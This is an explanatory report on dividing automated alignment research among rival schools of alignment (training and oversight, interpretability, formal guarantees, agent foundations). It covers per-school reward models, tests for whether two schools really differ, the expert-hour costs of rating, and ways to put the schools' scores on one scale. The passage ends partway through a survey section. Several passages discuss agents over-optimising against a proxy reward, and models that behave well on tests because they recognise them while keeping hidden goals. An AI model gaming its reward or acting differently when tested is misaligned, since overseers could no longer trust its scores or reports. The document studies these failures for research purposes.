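# Dividing automated alignment research among rival schools, each with its own reward model

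## Dividing AI research effort among rival schools of alignment

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether a given system does. The field is young, and researchers disagree about its central problem. Some want better ways to train and supervise the language models that companies already sell. Others want to read a model's internal workings, or to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. Still others think nobody yet understands what a "goal" or an "agent" is well enough to attempt any of this. A school is a group of alignment researchers who share a view of the problem and of what counts as progress on it, and its agenda is the research it pursues.

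For most of the field's history, how much effort each school got depended on what researchers believed in and what funders found persuasive. AI systems now do some of the research. They run on compute (processor time), which one organisation can buy in bulk and use for any school's research, so someone has to decide how much each school gets.

### Research agents and reward models

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. They had the agents try to fix one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in a smaller model. An agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains the smaller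 model with it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, checks the score on public safety benchmarks, and tries again.

The benchmark score guides that loop. When a problem has no benchmark, the signal has to come from people's opinions of the work, but experts cannot read everything that a few hundred agents write. Developers therefore collect expert ratings of some hundreds or thousands of pieces and train a reward model to predict the numerical rating an expert would give to a piece no expert has seen. Scoring a piece this way costs very little compared with paying an expert to spend an afternoon on it.

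Developers can use a reward model's score to choose among agents' proposals, for example by running the five highest-scoring of fifty. They can also train the agents on the score, which has a deeper effect. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong and colleagues had a model write a group of candidate ideas from the same seed paper. A judge model compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, so an idea that beat five of its seven rivals earned 5/7. Training makes the writer more likely to produce ideas like the winners, and after enough rounds it picks up the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones. If training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the experts' own opinion of the work falls, which is called over-optimisation.

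### Why anyone needs the ratings

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, have no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

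Fuzziness does little harm when people can still judge correctly, as they can when deciding whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it so. Problems arise on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop it. A reward model trained on the judgements of physicists in 1880 would presumably have marked down any proposal that did without the aether.

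On their account, alignment has more of these tasks than most fields because researchers cannot observe what they care about. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers study stand-ins (weaker models, honesty tests, signals from inside the network) and then judge what the results imply. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announces the study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and turns to common failures because benchmarks can quantify them. Designing those benchmarks still requires judgement. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, therefore classes the design of metrics with conceptual research, the theoretical or judgement-driven kind, although in current practice the people who run experiments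 also do it.

Deciding which research to fund is itself hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues make this point in a footnote, where they say that steering a body of research and allocating resources efficiently between its directions requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. Africa (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He expects AI to take over the technical execution quickly, and sees the bottleneck as turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing among directions.

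Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback is not enough for hard-to-supervise tasks, since approval does not show that the work is correct, and training for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Giving each school its own reward model does not answer this objection. It might keep one school's blind spots from shaping every agent, but all the schools can share the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues prefer two alternatives: training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over, and breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. They acknowledge that both have unsolved problems, so for now an organisation that wants agents to do this work has little to rely on besides expert ratings.

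### Four schools

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers dozens of agendas. It describes how each is meant to help and, for many, gives a rough count of the people working on it. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the counts are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Much of the list falls into four broad schools.

The school of training and oversight methods works on current commercial models. Its members shape a model's behaviour by rewarding good outputs, and look for ways for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones, for instance by having two AI systems argue before a human judge. They count it as progress when a model behaves badly less often on tests without losing ability, or when a supervisor makes fewer mistakes. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 staff "in some sense" adjust models in this way, which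 makes this the largest school by head count.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, so that they can predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tested. They test an explanation by changing the part of the network it describes and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted. The school is itself divided, because a pragmatic wing would rather apply lightweight tools to a concrete safety problem than reverse-engineer the whole network.

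Researchers who pursue formal guarantees want a proof, or at least a numerical bound, showing that a system's outputs comply with a written safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. Some prove a weaker result, that a training or oversight procedure would succeed with enough data and computing power. They consider it progress to prove a theorem or to write a specification precise enough to prove theorems about.

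Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the four schools. Its members want exact definitions of agency, optimisation and abstraction, and an account of how an agent could rewrite itself without losing its goals. They count it as progress to find a definition that holds whatever the agent is made of, or to prove that some hoped-for design is impossible. Very few people work on the agendas in and around this school. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people work on self-modifying agents and three on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme.

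The four schools would probably judge the same paper differently. In the one by Chen and colleagues, for example, the agents' best methods reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the gains held on a benchmark kept out of training and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A member of the training school would probably rate it highly. An interpretability researcher would ask what had changed inside the model, since a network can stop showing a fault while keeping whatever produced it. Someone who works on formal guarantees would see no bound on behaviour outside the tests, and an agent-foundations researcher might say that the benchmarks assume a particular account of what deception is.

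These reactions reflect a disagreement about what kind of system is coming. The case for steadily adjusting current models, as Arb Research sets it out, assumes that training will not produce a system with hidden goals of its own and that deceiving the trainers at the first attempt is hard. If so, better test scores are good evidence of alignment. Researchers who work on guarantees plan for the worst case, in which a system behaves well on tests because it recognises them and the same scores provide almost no evidence. The schools do not divide neatly on this question, since debate between AI systems belongs with oversight but also aims at the worst case. Still, the question explains more of the dispute than differences in technique do.

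Any estimate of how far apart the four would score such a paper is a guess, because Arb Research collected critiques, not ratings. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and asks what that ongoing disagreement implies about how well humans can evaluate such work directly. He does not quantify the disagreement.

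### One reward model or several

Suppose an organisation trains a single reward model, called a pooled reward model, on ratings from 100 experts. Each expert rates two papers from −2 to +2, and members of the same school agree with each other. The numbers below are invented.

| School | Raters | Paper A: a training method that lowers deception scores | Paper B: a proof about self-modifying agents |
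|---|---|---|---|
| Training and oversight | 60 | +2 | −1 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | −1 |
| Formal guarantees | 10 | −1 | +1 |
| Agent foundations | 5 | −1 | +2 |
| Average over all raters | 100 | +1.05 | −0.65 |

If training penalises squared error, a model that must predict a rating without knowing who gave it does best by predicting the average. The pooled model therefore scores A far above B, and agents that train against it stop producing work like B. If the agent-foundations raters changed their score for B from +2 to −2, the average would fall by only 0.2. Their view counts for so little because of who happened to fill in the forms, not because anyone decided it should.

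Reweighting the raters does not solve the problem. If each school counts equally, A averages 0 and B averages +0.25, so B moves ahead of A. Any pooled model requires deciding how much each rater's opinion counts, and that in effect decides what the agents will work on.

Carnegie Mellon University describes a method that preserves disagreement among annotators instead of averaging it. It produces a set of reward functions such that, for any two answers, the fraction of functions that prefer one matches the fraction of annotators who prefer it. With the invented raters, 85 per cent of the functions would favour A and 15 per cent would favour B. This represents the disagreement more accurately, but each view's share still depends on how many annotators hold it. Because the method does not sort annotators into groups, it offers no way to give a school of five people more than a twentieth of the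 weight.

The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each school, which learns only from that school's members and steers only that school's agents. Agent-foundations agents then keep producing work that agent-foundations researchers respect, whatever the other 95 raters think. But the school's five raters provide little training data, and each model absorbs its school's prejudices undiluted. Separate models also leave open how to divide compute among the schools, which pooling had settled implicitly. A score of 1.5 from the interpretability model isn't comparable to a 1.5 from the formal-guarantees model, so the scores can't show which school should get the next thousand hours of compute. A person, a committee or a rule has to divide the compute openly.

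### The allocator's job, and the parts of it that exist

The job runs roughly in this order:

1. Recruit raters from each school, train a reward model on each school's ratings, and check that the models differ where the schools do.
2. Estimate each school's prospects. That takes a credence, the probability that its approach is the one that works, and a returns curve, which gives the growth in useful output as compute grows.
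3. Work out the split that those estimates imply, supposing they deserve trust.
4. Choose a split that holds up if they do not, because no one can defend precise probabilities. Decision theorists call that situation deep uncertainty.
5. Reserve a minimum share for minority schools that the current estimates would starve.
6. Within each school's share, decide how much to spend on long shots, projects that will probably fail but could pay for the rest.
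7. Move compute between schools as results arrive.

As of November 2026 no published system does the whole of this, though several do pieces of it.

The closest work to per-school reward models uses individuals rather than schools. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters, two PhD students and three language models, and used each one to train its own idea-writing model. The two students preferred their own model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance. The system writes ideas but does not run experiments, and the paper does not address how much compute each rater's model should get. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes an approach that needs less compute, in which a reward model learns from scientists' ratings of hypotheses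 and its prompt includes the rater's own ideas to represent their perspective. A single model of this kind could perhaps stand in for several schools, if the prompt changed its ratings.

Work on dividing research effort has mostly relied on measured success. In *PrimeScientist*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that spreads a fixed budget over competing research plans. It samples widely at first and concentrates on the best branches as the budget runs out. It judges each plan by a task score between 0 and 1, which a proof about self-modifying agents doesn't have.

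The system in *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) is closer to a funding body. Its agents compete for a single pool of compute by answering calls for proposals, and three AI judges score every proposal, one on method, one on value for the compute requested and one on boldness. A human "mayor" writes the calls, chooses which groups of agents receive them, sets up the judges and fixes the size of the pool, but does not assign tasks. So far the mayor has directed the agents mainly towards pretraining language models, not alignment. Asaria and colleagues compare a panel of similar judges to a review panel "drawn from a single school" and regard their three judges as a minimum. The obvious next experiment is to put the schools' own reward models on the panel, which would require deciding how many votes each school gets.

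## Training a reward model for each school and checking that they differ

No published work trains a reward model on the ratings of a whole alignment school. The closest working example is TIGER, which Gu and colleagues built for five individual raters. These raters do not represent schools, and the ideas they scored span ten broad areas, from machine learning to law, so TIGER can't show that the members of a school share a taste. An organisation training reward models for schools would still follow almost the same steps, and TIGER's published results show where the problems begin.

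### Raters and items

Each school needs several raters, because a reward model trained on one person's ratings learns that person's judgments rather than the school's. The largest effort to rate alignment-style arguments has this problem. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains short critiques of positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and similar subjects where nobody can look up the answer. Experts scored each critique overall and for strength, correctness, clarity and other qualities. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings, and that one researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model trained on these ratings would mostly learn to agree with her.

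All the schools should rate the same items. If interpretability researchers rated only interpretability papers, a difference between their reward model and another school's could come from the papers rather than the researchers. Gu and colleagues took 400 research requests submitted to Hypogenic AI and had five language models each write one idea per request, which made 2,000 ideas. Every rater scored all 2,000 without seeing which model had written each one. The two PhD students marked how much they liked each idea from −2 to +2. The three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each idea out of 100 on seven qualities, including novelty and feasibility, and the sum was their score. For alignment, the requests would have to come from every school's agenda, or raters from a neglected school would be rating only ideas on other schools' subjects.

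The question the raters answer also matters. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions, since both sides of a philosophical dispute often agree on which arguments are important. If the same is true of alignment, two researchers who disagree about whether to fund a proof on self-modifying agents might give similar marks to an objection to it. An organisation that collected marks on arguments would then find fewer distinct schools than one that asked which project to run. The question about projects is the relevant one for steering research agents, and it is close to what the two students answered.

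### From ratings to a reward model

All five reward models in TIGER start from the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each trains on one rater's scores for 320 requests, and the other 80 requests serve to check it. For the students, training minimises

L = L_rank + 0.1 × L_total

The second term penalises the difference between the predicted and actual scores. It uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a single odd rating can't dominate the loss.

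The first term compares how the rater and the model order the five ideas within a request. It turns the rater's scores into shares that sum to one, with each idea's share proportional to exp(score / 0.5), does the same with the model's predictions, and penalises the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares. If a student scores five ideas 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the shares are about 84, 11, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.2 per cent. Most of the weight is on the favourite, so the model learns a lot about what the rater likes best and little about which of two dull ideas is duller. That suits the purpose, since agents will train towards the top of the scale. The language models also have a third term, which fits the seven separate marks.

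If each reward model were trained for a school instead of a person, its training data would contain several people's scores for the same idea, and a minority within the school would lose out in the same way as a small school does in a pooled model. Separate models would still pool scores, but within each school instead of across schools.

### Training an agent against each model

Each rater's agent in TIGER starts as Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. It writes eight ideas for a request, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write ideas like those that did better than the rest of the eight. The reward is the reward model's prediction minus a set of penalties:

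R = taste score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

Before the reward model sees an idea, another language model rewrites it in plain words without changing the content, so that persuasive wording earns no reward. A separate language model judges the quality of the original, marking it from 0 to 4 on each of faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The agent loses up to one point per criterion, calculated as (4 − mark) / 4. It also loses two points for a badly formatted answer and up to two for an overlong one.

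Gu and colleagues then had the raters compare ideas without knowing their source. Gemini picked its own agent's idea over GPT-4.1's on 52 of 76 held-out requests, Terra on 46 and Haiku on 43. Only Gemini's result is well outside what chance would produce, and the two students' majorities, as noted earlier, could also be luck. Training changed the agents a good deal, since Terra preferred its agent's idea to the untrained Qwen3-8B's in 60 of 76 comparisons. Terra preferred its agent's idea just as often when the untrained model wrote eight ideas and the reward model chose the best. Using a reward model only to filter a weak model's ideas therefore seems to add little.

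Terra compared the full version with versions that each lacked one part of the reward. The full version won 69 of 76 comparisons against the one without the quality judge, 51 against the one without the reward model, and 45 against the one without the rewriting step. The last result is again within the range of chance. Much of the reward's effect therefore comes from the quality judge, which is the same for every rater.

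Rival schools disagree about which contributions are significant, so a common judge of significance would in effect restore the pooled model. The quality penalties can subtract five points, more than the four-point range of a student's scale (−2 to +2). The judge's instructions say not to demand causal experiments of theoretical work, which would help agent foundations a little. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one judge for invented results and misreported literature, where the schools presumably agree, and let each school write its own instructions for significance and feasibility.

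### When two schools are really one

People may sort themselves into schools by who trained them or where they work, and still rate research alike. In that case a second reward model costs money and adds nothing. The check is to test how well each school's model predicts the other school's ratings. Gu and colleagues ran this check on their five raters. They took pairs of ideas that a rater had scored differently and counted how often a model ranked the pair as the rater had. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

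| Ratings to predict | Terra's model | Gemini's model | Haiku's model | PhD 1's model | PhD 2's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemini | 83.6 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Haiku | 82.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| PhD 1 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| PhD 2 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 80.0 |

PhD 1's reward model orders PhD 1's pairs correctly 76.6 per cent of the time. Haiku's model orders 54.4 per cent of the same pairs correctly, barely better than chance, and does worse than chance on PhD 2's pairs. An agent trained on Haiku's ratings would be close to useless to either student. Part of the gap may come from the inputs, though, because the models for the language-model raters also receive a literature review and the students' models do not.

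PhD 2's model gets 74.7 per cent on PhD 1's pairs, only 1.9 points below PhD 1's own model, but PhD 1's model falls 5.3 points short of PhD 2's own on PhD 2's pairs. The two students therefore look like one rater only in the first comparison, and any rule for merging raters has to check both directions. The asymmetry is larger for Terra and Haiku. Haiku's model predicts Terra's ratings almost as well as Terra's own model does, but Terra's model falls 9.0 points short of Haiku's own on Haiku's ratings. One possible reason is that Terra's scores are noisier, so a model trained on them learns a less precise version of preferences that the other language models apply more consistently.

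A test on 80 requests measures the gap between two models to within about three points either way. Gu and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 5.6 to 12.5 for the 9.0-point gap, and 5.6 to 11.2 for a similar gap between Terra and Gemini. They give no interval for the two students. If it is about as wide, the 1.9-point gap is noise and the 5.3-point gap probably isn't. Gu and colleagues also appear to have used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep. This favours a rater's own model, so the small gaps may be even smaller than measured.

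A gap says what a school would lose by using the other school's model as it stands. Merging is a little different, because the merged model trains on both schools' ratings. For either school,

merged accuracy − own accuracy = gain from the extra ratings − loss from the other school's different taste

and both sides are measurable without collecting any more ratings, since the organisation can simply train the merged model and test it. The rule that follows is to merge two schools if the merged model predicts each school's held-out ratings at least as well as that school's own model does, within the error of the test. If it does worse for either school, they stay apart. The cross-predictions serve as a cheap screen. When both gaps are under about three points, it is worth training the merged model, and when either is well above that, it probably isn't. Gemini and Haiku pass the screen, with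 gaps of 0.6 and 1.0. The two students fail it on one side, and Terra fails it with both of the other language models.

Any two people can also disagree, whatever their schools. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 out of 100 against their human raters, because the raters disagree with one another even when they use a detailed rubric. A difference between schools means something only if it exceeds the difference among members of one school. Ten raters, five from each of two schools, can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. For each division, the organisation can compute how much better people agree within the groups than across them. If the real schools don't rank among the top six or so, they are hard to distinguish from random groups. This test needs only scores on shared items, and the organisation should run it before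 training any reward model.

Averages can also hide important disagreements. Suppose two schools agree on 97 per cent of pairs, because one idea in each pair is plainly bad, and have opposite preferences on the other 3 per cent. Even perfect models would then show a gap of only three points, and the screen would favour merging the schools, although those few pairs might determine what the agents work on. The held-out items should therefore include many pairs in which both ideas are good by some school's standards.

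The last check comes after the agents have trained. Gu and colleagues had the three language-model raters compare ideas from their own agent with ideas from the other raters' agents, on 30 requests for each pairing. The raters preferred the other agent's ideas between 1 and 11 times out of 30, and 52 times out of 180 overall, so agents trained on different ratings do write different ideas. Gemini and Haiku have almost interchangeable reward models, yet each preferred its own agent's ideas in 19 of 30 comparisons. That could be luck, or come from a training setting that Gu and colleagues changed for Gemini's agent alone. It would also be expected if training pushed each agent towards the places where two similar reward models differ. An organisation that merges two schools based on their ratings should probably have both schools look at the merged agent's work afterwards. The two students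 took no part in these comparisons, so nobody has run this check with human raters.

### What happens when training goes on

TIGER's reward models stay fixed once the agents start training against them, which may be harmless over a short run. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied a longer run on a task close to the one this report considers. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to read a proposal for an alignment project and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers.

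Human experts would have been too expensive, so Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for them. It wrote a report on each plan and gave it a mark out of 100. Haiku itself played the part of the reward model, which Ye and Benton call the proxy. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (expert's mark after training − mark before) / (best achievable mark − mark before)

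Haiku was trained directly on the expert's marks to find the best achievable mark. This took on the order of 100,000 graded plans and raised the average mark by 18 points.

When they trained against Haiku's own marks, with no help from the expert, over-optimisation set in within a few hundred training steps. Training had recovered 39 per cent of the gap when the expert's mark began to fall. Giving the proxy a rubric drawn from the expert's reports recovered about 35 per cent, no better than training without the expert's help, though it used about a thirtieth as many expert-graded plans as direct training. Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's reports recovered the whole gap with about a tenth of the expert grading that direct training needed.

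The expert's repeated grading mattered because ratings collected only before training describe work that the agents soon stop producing. In the lighter version, the expert graded 3,000 plans at the start and another 1,500 after every 250 steps, always plans that the agent had just written. In a parallel experiment on short stories with a smaller model, Ye and Benton retrained the writer from scratch against proxies from different rounds. Proxies trained on two or three rounds of the expert's feedback recovered the full gap, but the one trained only on feedback about the untrained writer's stories did not.

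In the story experiment, a proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical ratings broke down within 200 steps every time, even after fresh data. A proxy that learned from the written comments did not break down, and leaving out the numbers did no harm. TIGER's reward models learn from numbers alone. They may have avoided a breakdown because of the quality penalties or because the training was short, but Gu and colleagues did not test which. A school's raters should still write down their reasons, since these seem to be more valuable than the numbers.

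The result has several limitations. A language model's judgement is presumably easier for another language model to learn than a person's is, and Ye and Benton call the stand-in a simplification. They ran each method only once or twice. All the proposals were for empirical projects, with none on formal guarantees or agent foundations. The instructions to the expert define 100 as a plan by a world-class alignment researcher, which assumes that the schools agree on who those researchers are.

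### The bill for each school

A school's bill in expert hours is

hours = (initial ratings + updates × ratings per update) × minutes per rating / 60

Cooper and colleagues found that rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Rating a research idea of a few paragraphs might take about as long. Rating a 1,000-word experiment plan with a written report would take longer, so the figures below are a minimum for that case.

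*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) provides a much cheaper precedent. It fine-tuned an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred of Cooper and colleagues' rated critiques (343 in one training run). The model reads a critique and outputs a single digit as its score. The training target is a bell curve around the expert's score, so near misses are penalized only slightly. On critiques it had not seen, the tuned model closed about half the gap between the untuned model's performance and that of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

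Most of the improvement came from recognising very poor critiques. Before training, the model gave 29 per cent of the worst machine-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more out of 1, and afterwards it gave none of them that score. The improvement survived when the researchers had the critiques reworded. This rules out the simplest version of the worry that the model had only learned to recognise machine prose, since machine-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak. Training for four times as long on fewer critiques cut the error further, so the researchers had stopped too early. They have not yet trained an agent against the model, and they expect that one would find ways to exploit it.

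The table sets out the hours for one school. The number of updates, three, is an assumption, and so are the five raters.

| Scheme | Ratings per school | Hours at 5 minutes | Hours at 15 minutes | Weeks for each of five raters at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of arguments, no agent training | 343 | 29 | 86 | 0.4 |
| TIGER, rated once | 2,000 | 167 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Ye and Benton, lighter version | 7,500 | 625 | 1,875 | 9.4 |
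| Ye and Benton, heavier version | 15,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 18.8 |

An organisation with 2,000 expert hours, about a year's work for one person, could give 23 schools a judge of arguments, four schools a model on TIGER's scale, or one school a model that it keeps up to date as the agent trains. The lighter and heavier versions both recovered the whole gap in the alignment setting, so there is no evident reason to use the heavier one. Nobody knows how many fewer hours would be enough. In the story setting, the proxy's agreement with the expert fell after a small batch of examples and recovered only with a larger one, so Ye and Benton recommend starting with a large batch.

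Finding raters is probably harder than paying them. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, 500 hours cost $75,000. But a small school's model needs as many ratings as a large school's. The training and oversight school could spread 1,875 hours over a hundred people, at about 19 hours each. In agent foundations, five raters would be a large fraction of the researchers on some agendas, and each would give up more than nine weeks. A separate model matters most for the schools with the fewest people to build it. Checking whether two schools differ also uses ratings. The 80 held-out requests in TIGER took 400 of each rater's 2,000 scores, and halving the three-point error would take four times as many.

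Splitting a school in two makes this worse, since each half has half the raters but still needs a full set of ratings. With a budget of 2,000 hours, three or four schools seems to be the practical limit for steering agents, assuming TIGER's one round of ratings is enough. A fifth school would be worth the extra hours only if the merging test showed a large gap.

A strong language model might not be able to stand in for a school as Opus 4.5 stood in for the experts. In the two students' rows, models trained on Gemini's or Haiku's ratings predicted the students' ratings badly. Models trained on Terra's ratings did better, at 67 and 62 per cent, but still fell well short of the students' own models. A language model might do better if it read a school's papers and a few dozen of its ratings first, rather than rating as itself. The organisation could test this on the same held-out pairs before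 relying on it.

### Citations as a free pooled judge

A school can avoid the expense of collecting new judgements by using ones that researchers have already made. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues used citations to train a judge model that compares ideas in pairs. From 2.1 million papers, they built 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period and one had many more citations. They rewarded the model for naming the more cited paper from titles and abstracts alone. The most accurate version got 82.7 per cent of test pairs right, up from 69.7 before training and slightly more than GPT-5.4's 81.6. It did about as well on papers from 2025, after the training data ended, and better at predicting which of two submissions to a machine-learning conference had received the higher review scores.

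No one had to rate the pairs, and there are about 360 times as many of them as there were ideas for each of TIGER's raters to score. But a citation count is a pooled reward model that weights each school by how many papers it writes. A proof about self-modifying agents competes with other papers in its category for the attention of researchers who mostly work on something else. Tong and colleagues note a related weakness, that some papers with high potential gather few citations at first. The method can't distinguish these papers from bad ones until the citations arrive, so an agent trained on this judge would learn to avoid writing both kinds.

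Still, part of what the judge learned seems to be common to all fields. When Tong and colleagues trained it only on computer science papers, it also improved on mathematics, physics and the remaining fields, by between a third and a little over half as much as when they trained it on all fields. Some of the shortfall may be due to the smaller training set. If alignment schools also share some standards and differ on others, a citation-trained judge could supply the shared standards, and each school's few hundred or few thousand ratings would only have to teach it where that school differs. Nobody has tried this, and it might not work, because the judge would start with a preference for popular topics that a small school's ratings would have to undo.

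Citations could also be split by school, by counting only those in a school's own papers. The training school writes enough papers for this to work, but the three people Arb Research counts in the learning-theoretic agenda do not.

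## Estimating how promising each school is

Once each school has a reward model, the allocator can predict which of fifty interpretability projects interpretability researchers would respect most. It can't use the scores to decide how much compute interpretability should get, because the raters behind them assume their own school's view of the problem. If training does produce systems with hidden goals that behave well on every test, the training school's agents could write paper after paper that their reward model gives top scores, and none would solve the problem.

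The allocator therefore also needs a credence, or probability of being right, for each school. Putting all the schools' scores on a common scale and seeing whose projects rank highest is not a reliable way to get one. Philosophers have studied nearly the same problem, because someone unsure which moral theory is true also has to combine verdicts that come in different units.

### Putting the schools' scores on one scale

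Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare rules that create a common unit by giving some statistic the same value for every theory. Applied to schools, the total for a project p is

total(p) = sum over schools of [credence × score(p) / spread]

where "spread" measures how widely that school's scores vary. Under the equal-range rule, it is the gap between the school's highest and lowest scores. Under the equal-variance rule, it is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the school's average.

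Another option is to discard the scores and keep only each school's ranking of the projects. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) similarly treats the choice among moral theories as a voting problem. Under the Borda count, a well-known voting rule that uses only rankings, each school gives a project one point for every project it ranks lower and half a point for every tie.

These rules can rank the same two projects differently. Suppose we give two schools equal credence, and their reward models score the same ten projects. The formal-guarantees model gives +1 to five projects and −1 to the other five. The interpretability model gives 0 to eight projects, +2 to one and −2 to one. Project A gets +1 from the formal-guarantees model and 0 from the interpretability model, while Project B gets −1 and +2.

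| Rule | Project A | Project B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Tie |
| Equal range (divide by 2 and by 4) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | A |
| Equal variance (divide by 1 and by 0.89) | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 2.24 = 1.24 | B |
| Borda count | 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 | 2 + 9 = 11 | A |

The equal-range rule gives the difference between a pass and a fail in the formal-guarantees school the same weight as the difference between the interpretability school's best and worst projects. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the rule for this reason. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent sure of a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The rule treats that lie under the second theory as being as bad as ten billion lives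 of agony under the first, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory were only 0.000001 per cent. A small school that grades all work as pass or fail would have the same kind of outsized influence on an allocator's decisions.

Their case for equal variance starts from a theory that scores every option the same. Such a theory can't affect any decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from all being equal. This works out to the standard deviation if distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, and to the range if it is the largest single deviation. They also find that equal variance is the only rule under which a tiny increase in credence in any theory improves decisions by the same amount, judged by that theory's own standard. They hold this conclusion only tentatively. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher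 who worked with the three of them, describes the search as in a certain sense a failure, because it found no clearly best rule.

The same post notes that raters can game any reasonable rule of this kind by lying, unless one party decides everything. In the example, the formal-guarantees raters could keep +1 for A and −1 for B and mark the other eight projects 0. Their standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.45, and under equal variance A would beat B by 2.24 to 0. Raters who know the formula could teach their reward model to score projects this way.

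The result also depends on which projects are in the pool. Under the Borda count, adding two projects that the interpretability model places between A and B turns A's narrow win into a narrow loss. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that any statistical rule that rescales scores for each decision can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. An allocator can avoid this by calculating each school's spread once, on a fixed set of projects such as the items that every school's raters scored.

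Rescaling still cannot supply the credence, which the formula also needs, or show whether a school currently has any good projects. If the agent-foundations model lowered all ten scores by two points, the order of the totals would stay the same, even though the allocator would want to know that the school thought poorly of every project. Rescaling can also hide a bad reward model. A model trained on a few noisy ratings tends to guess near the average, so its scores bunch together, and dividing by their small spread gives its guesses as much influence as an accurate model's scores.

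Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. They disagree about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how they really compare. The objection seems stronger for schools of alignment, because there is presumably a fact about which approaches would work. Equal influence may be a fair way to settle an argument between schools, but it isn't evidence about that fact.

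### Asking researchers

The most detailed attempt to get such evidence from experts is *Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025, but only 53 did. Respondents chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated only the areas in those categories.

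O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

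Their categories don't match the four schools, but some areas clearly belong to one of them.

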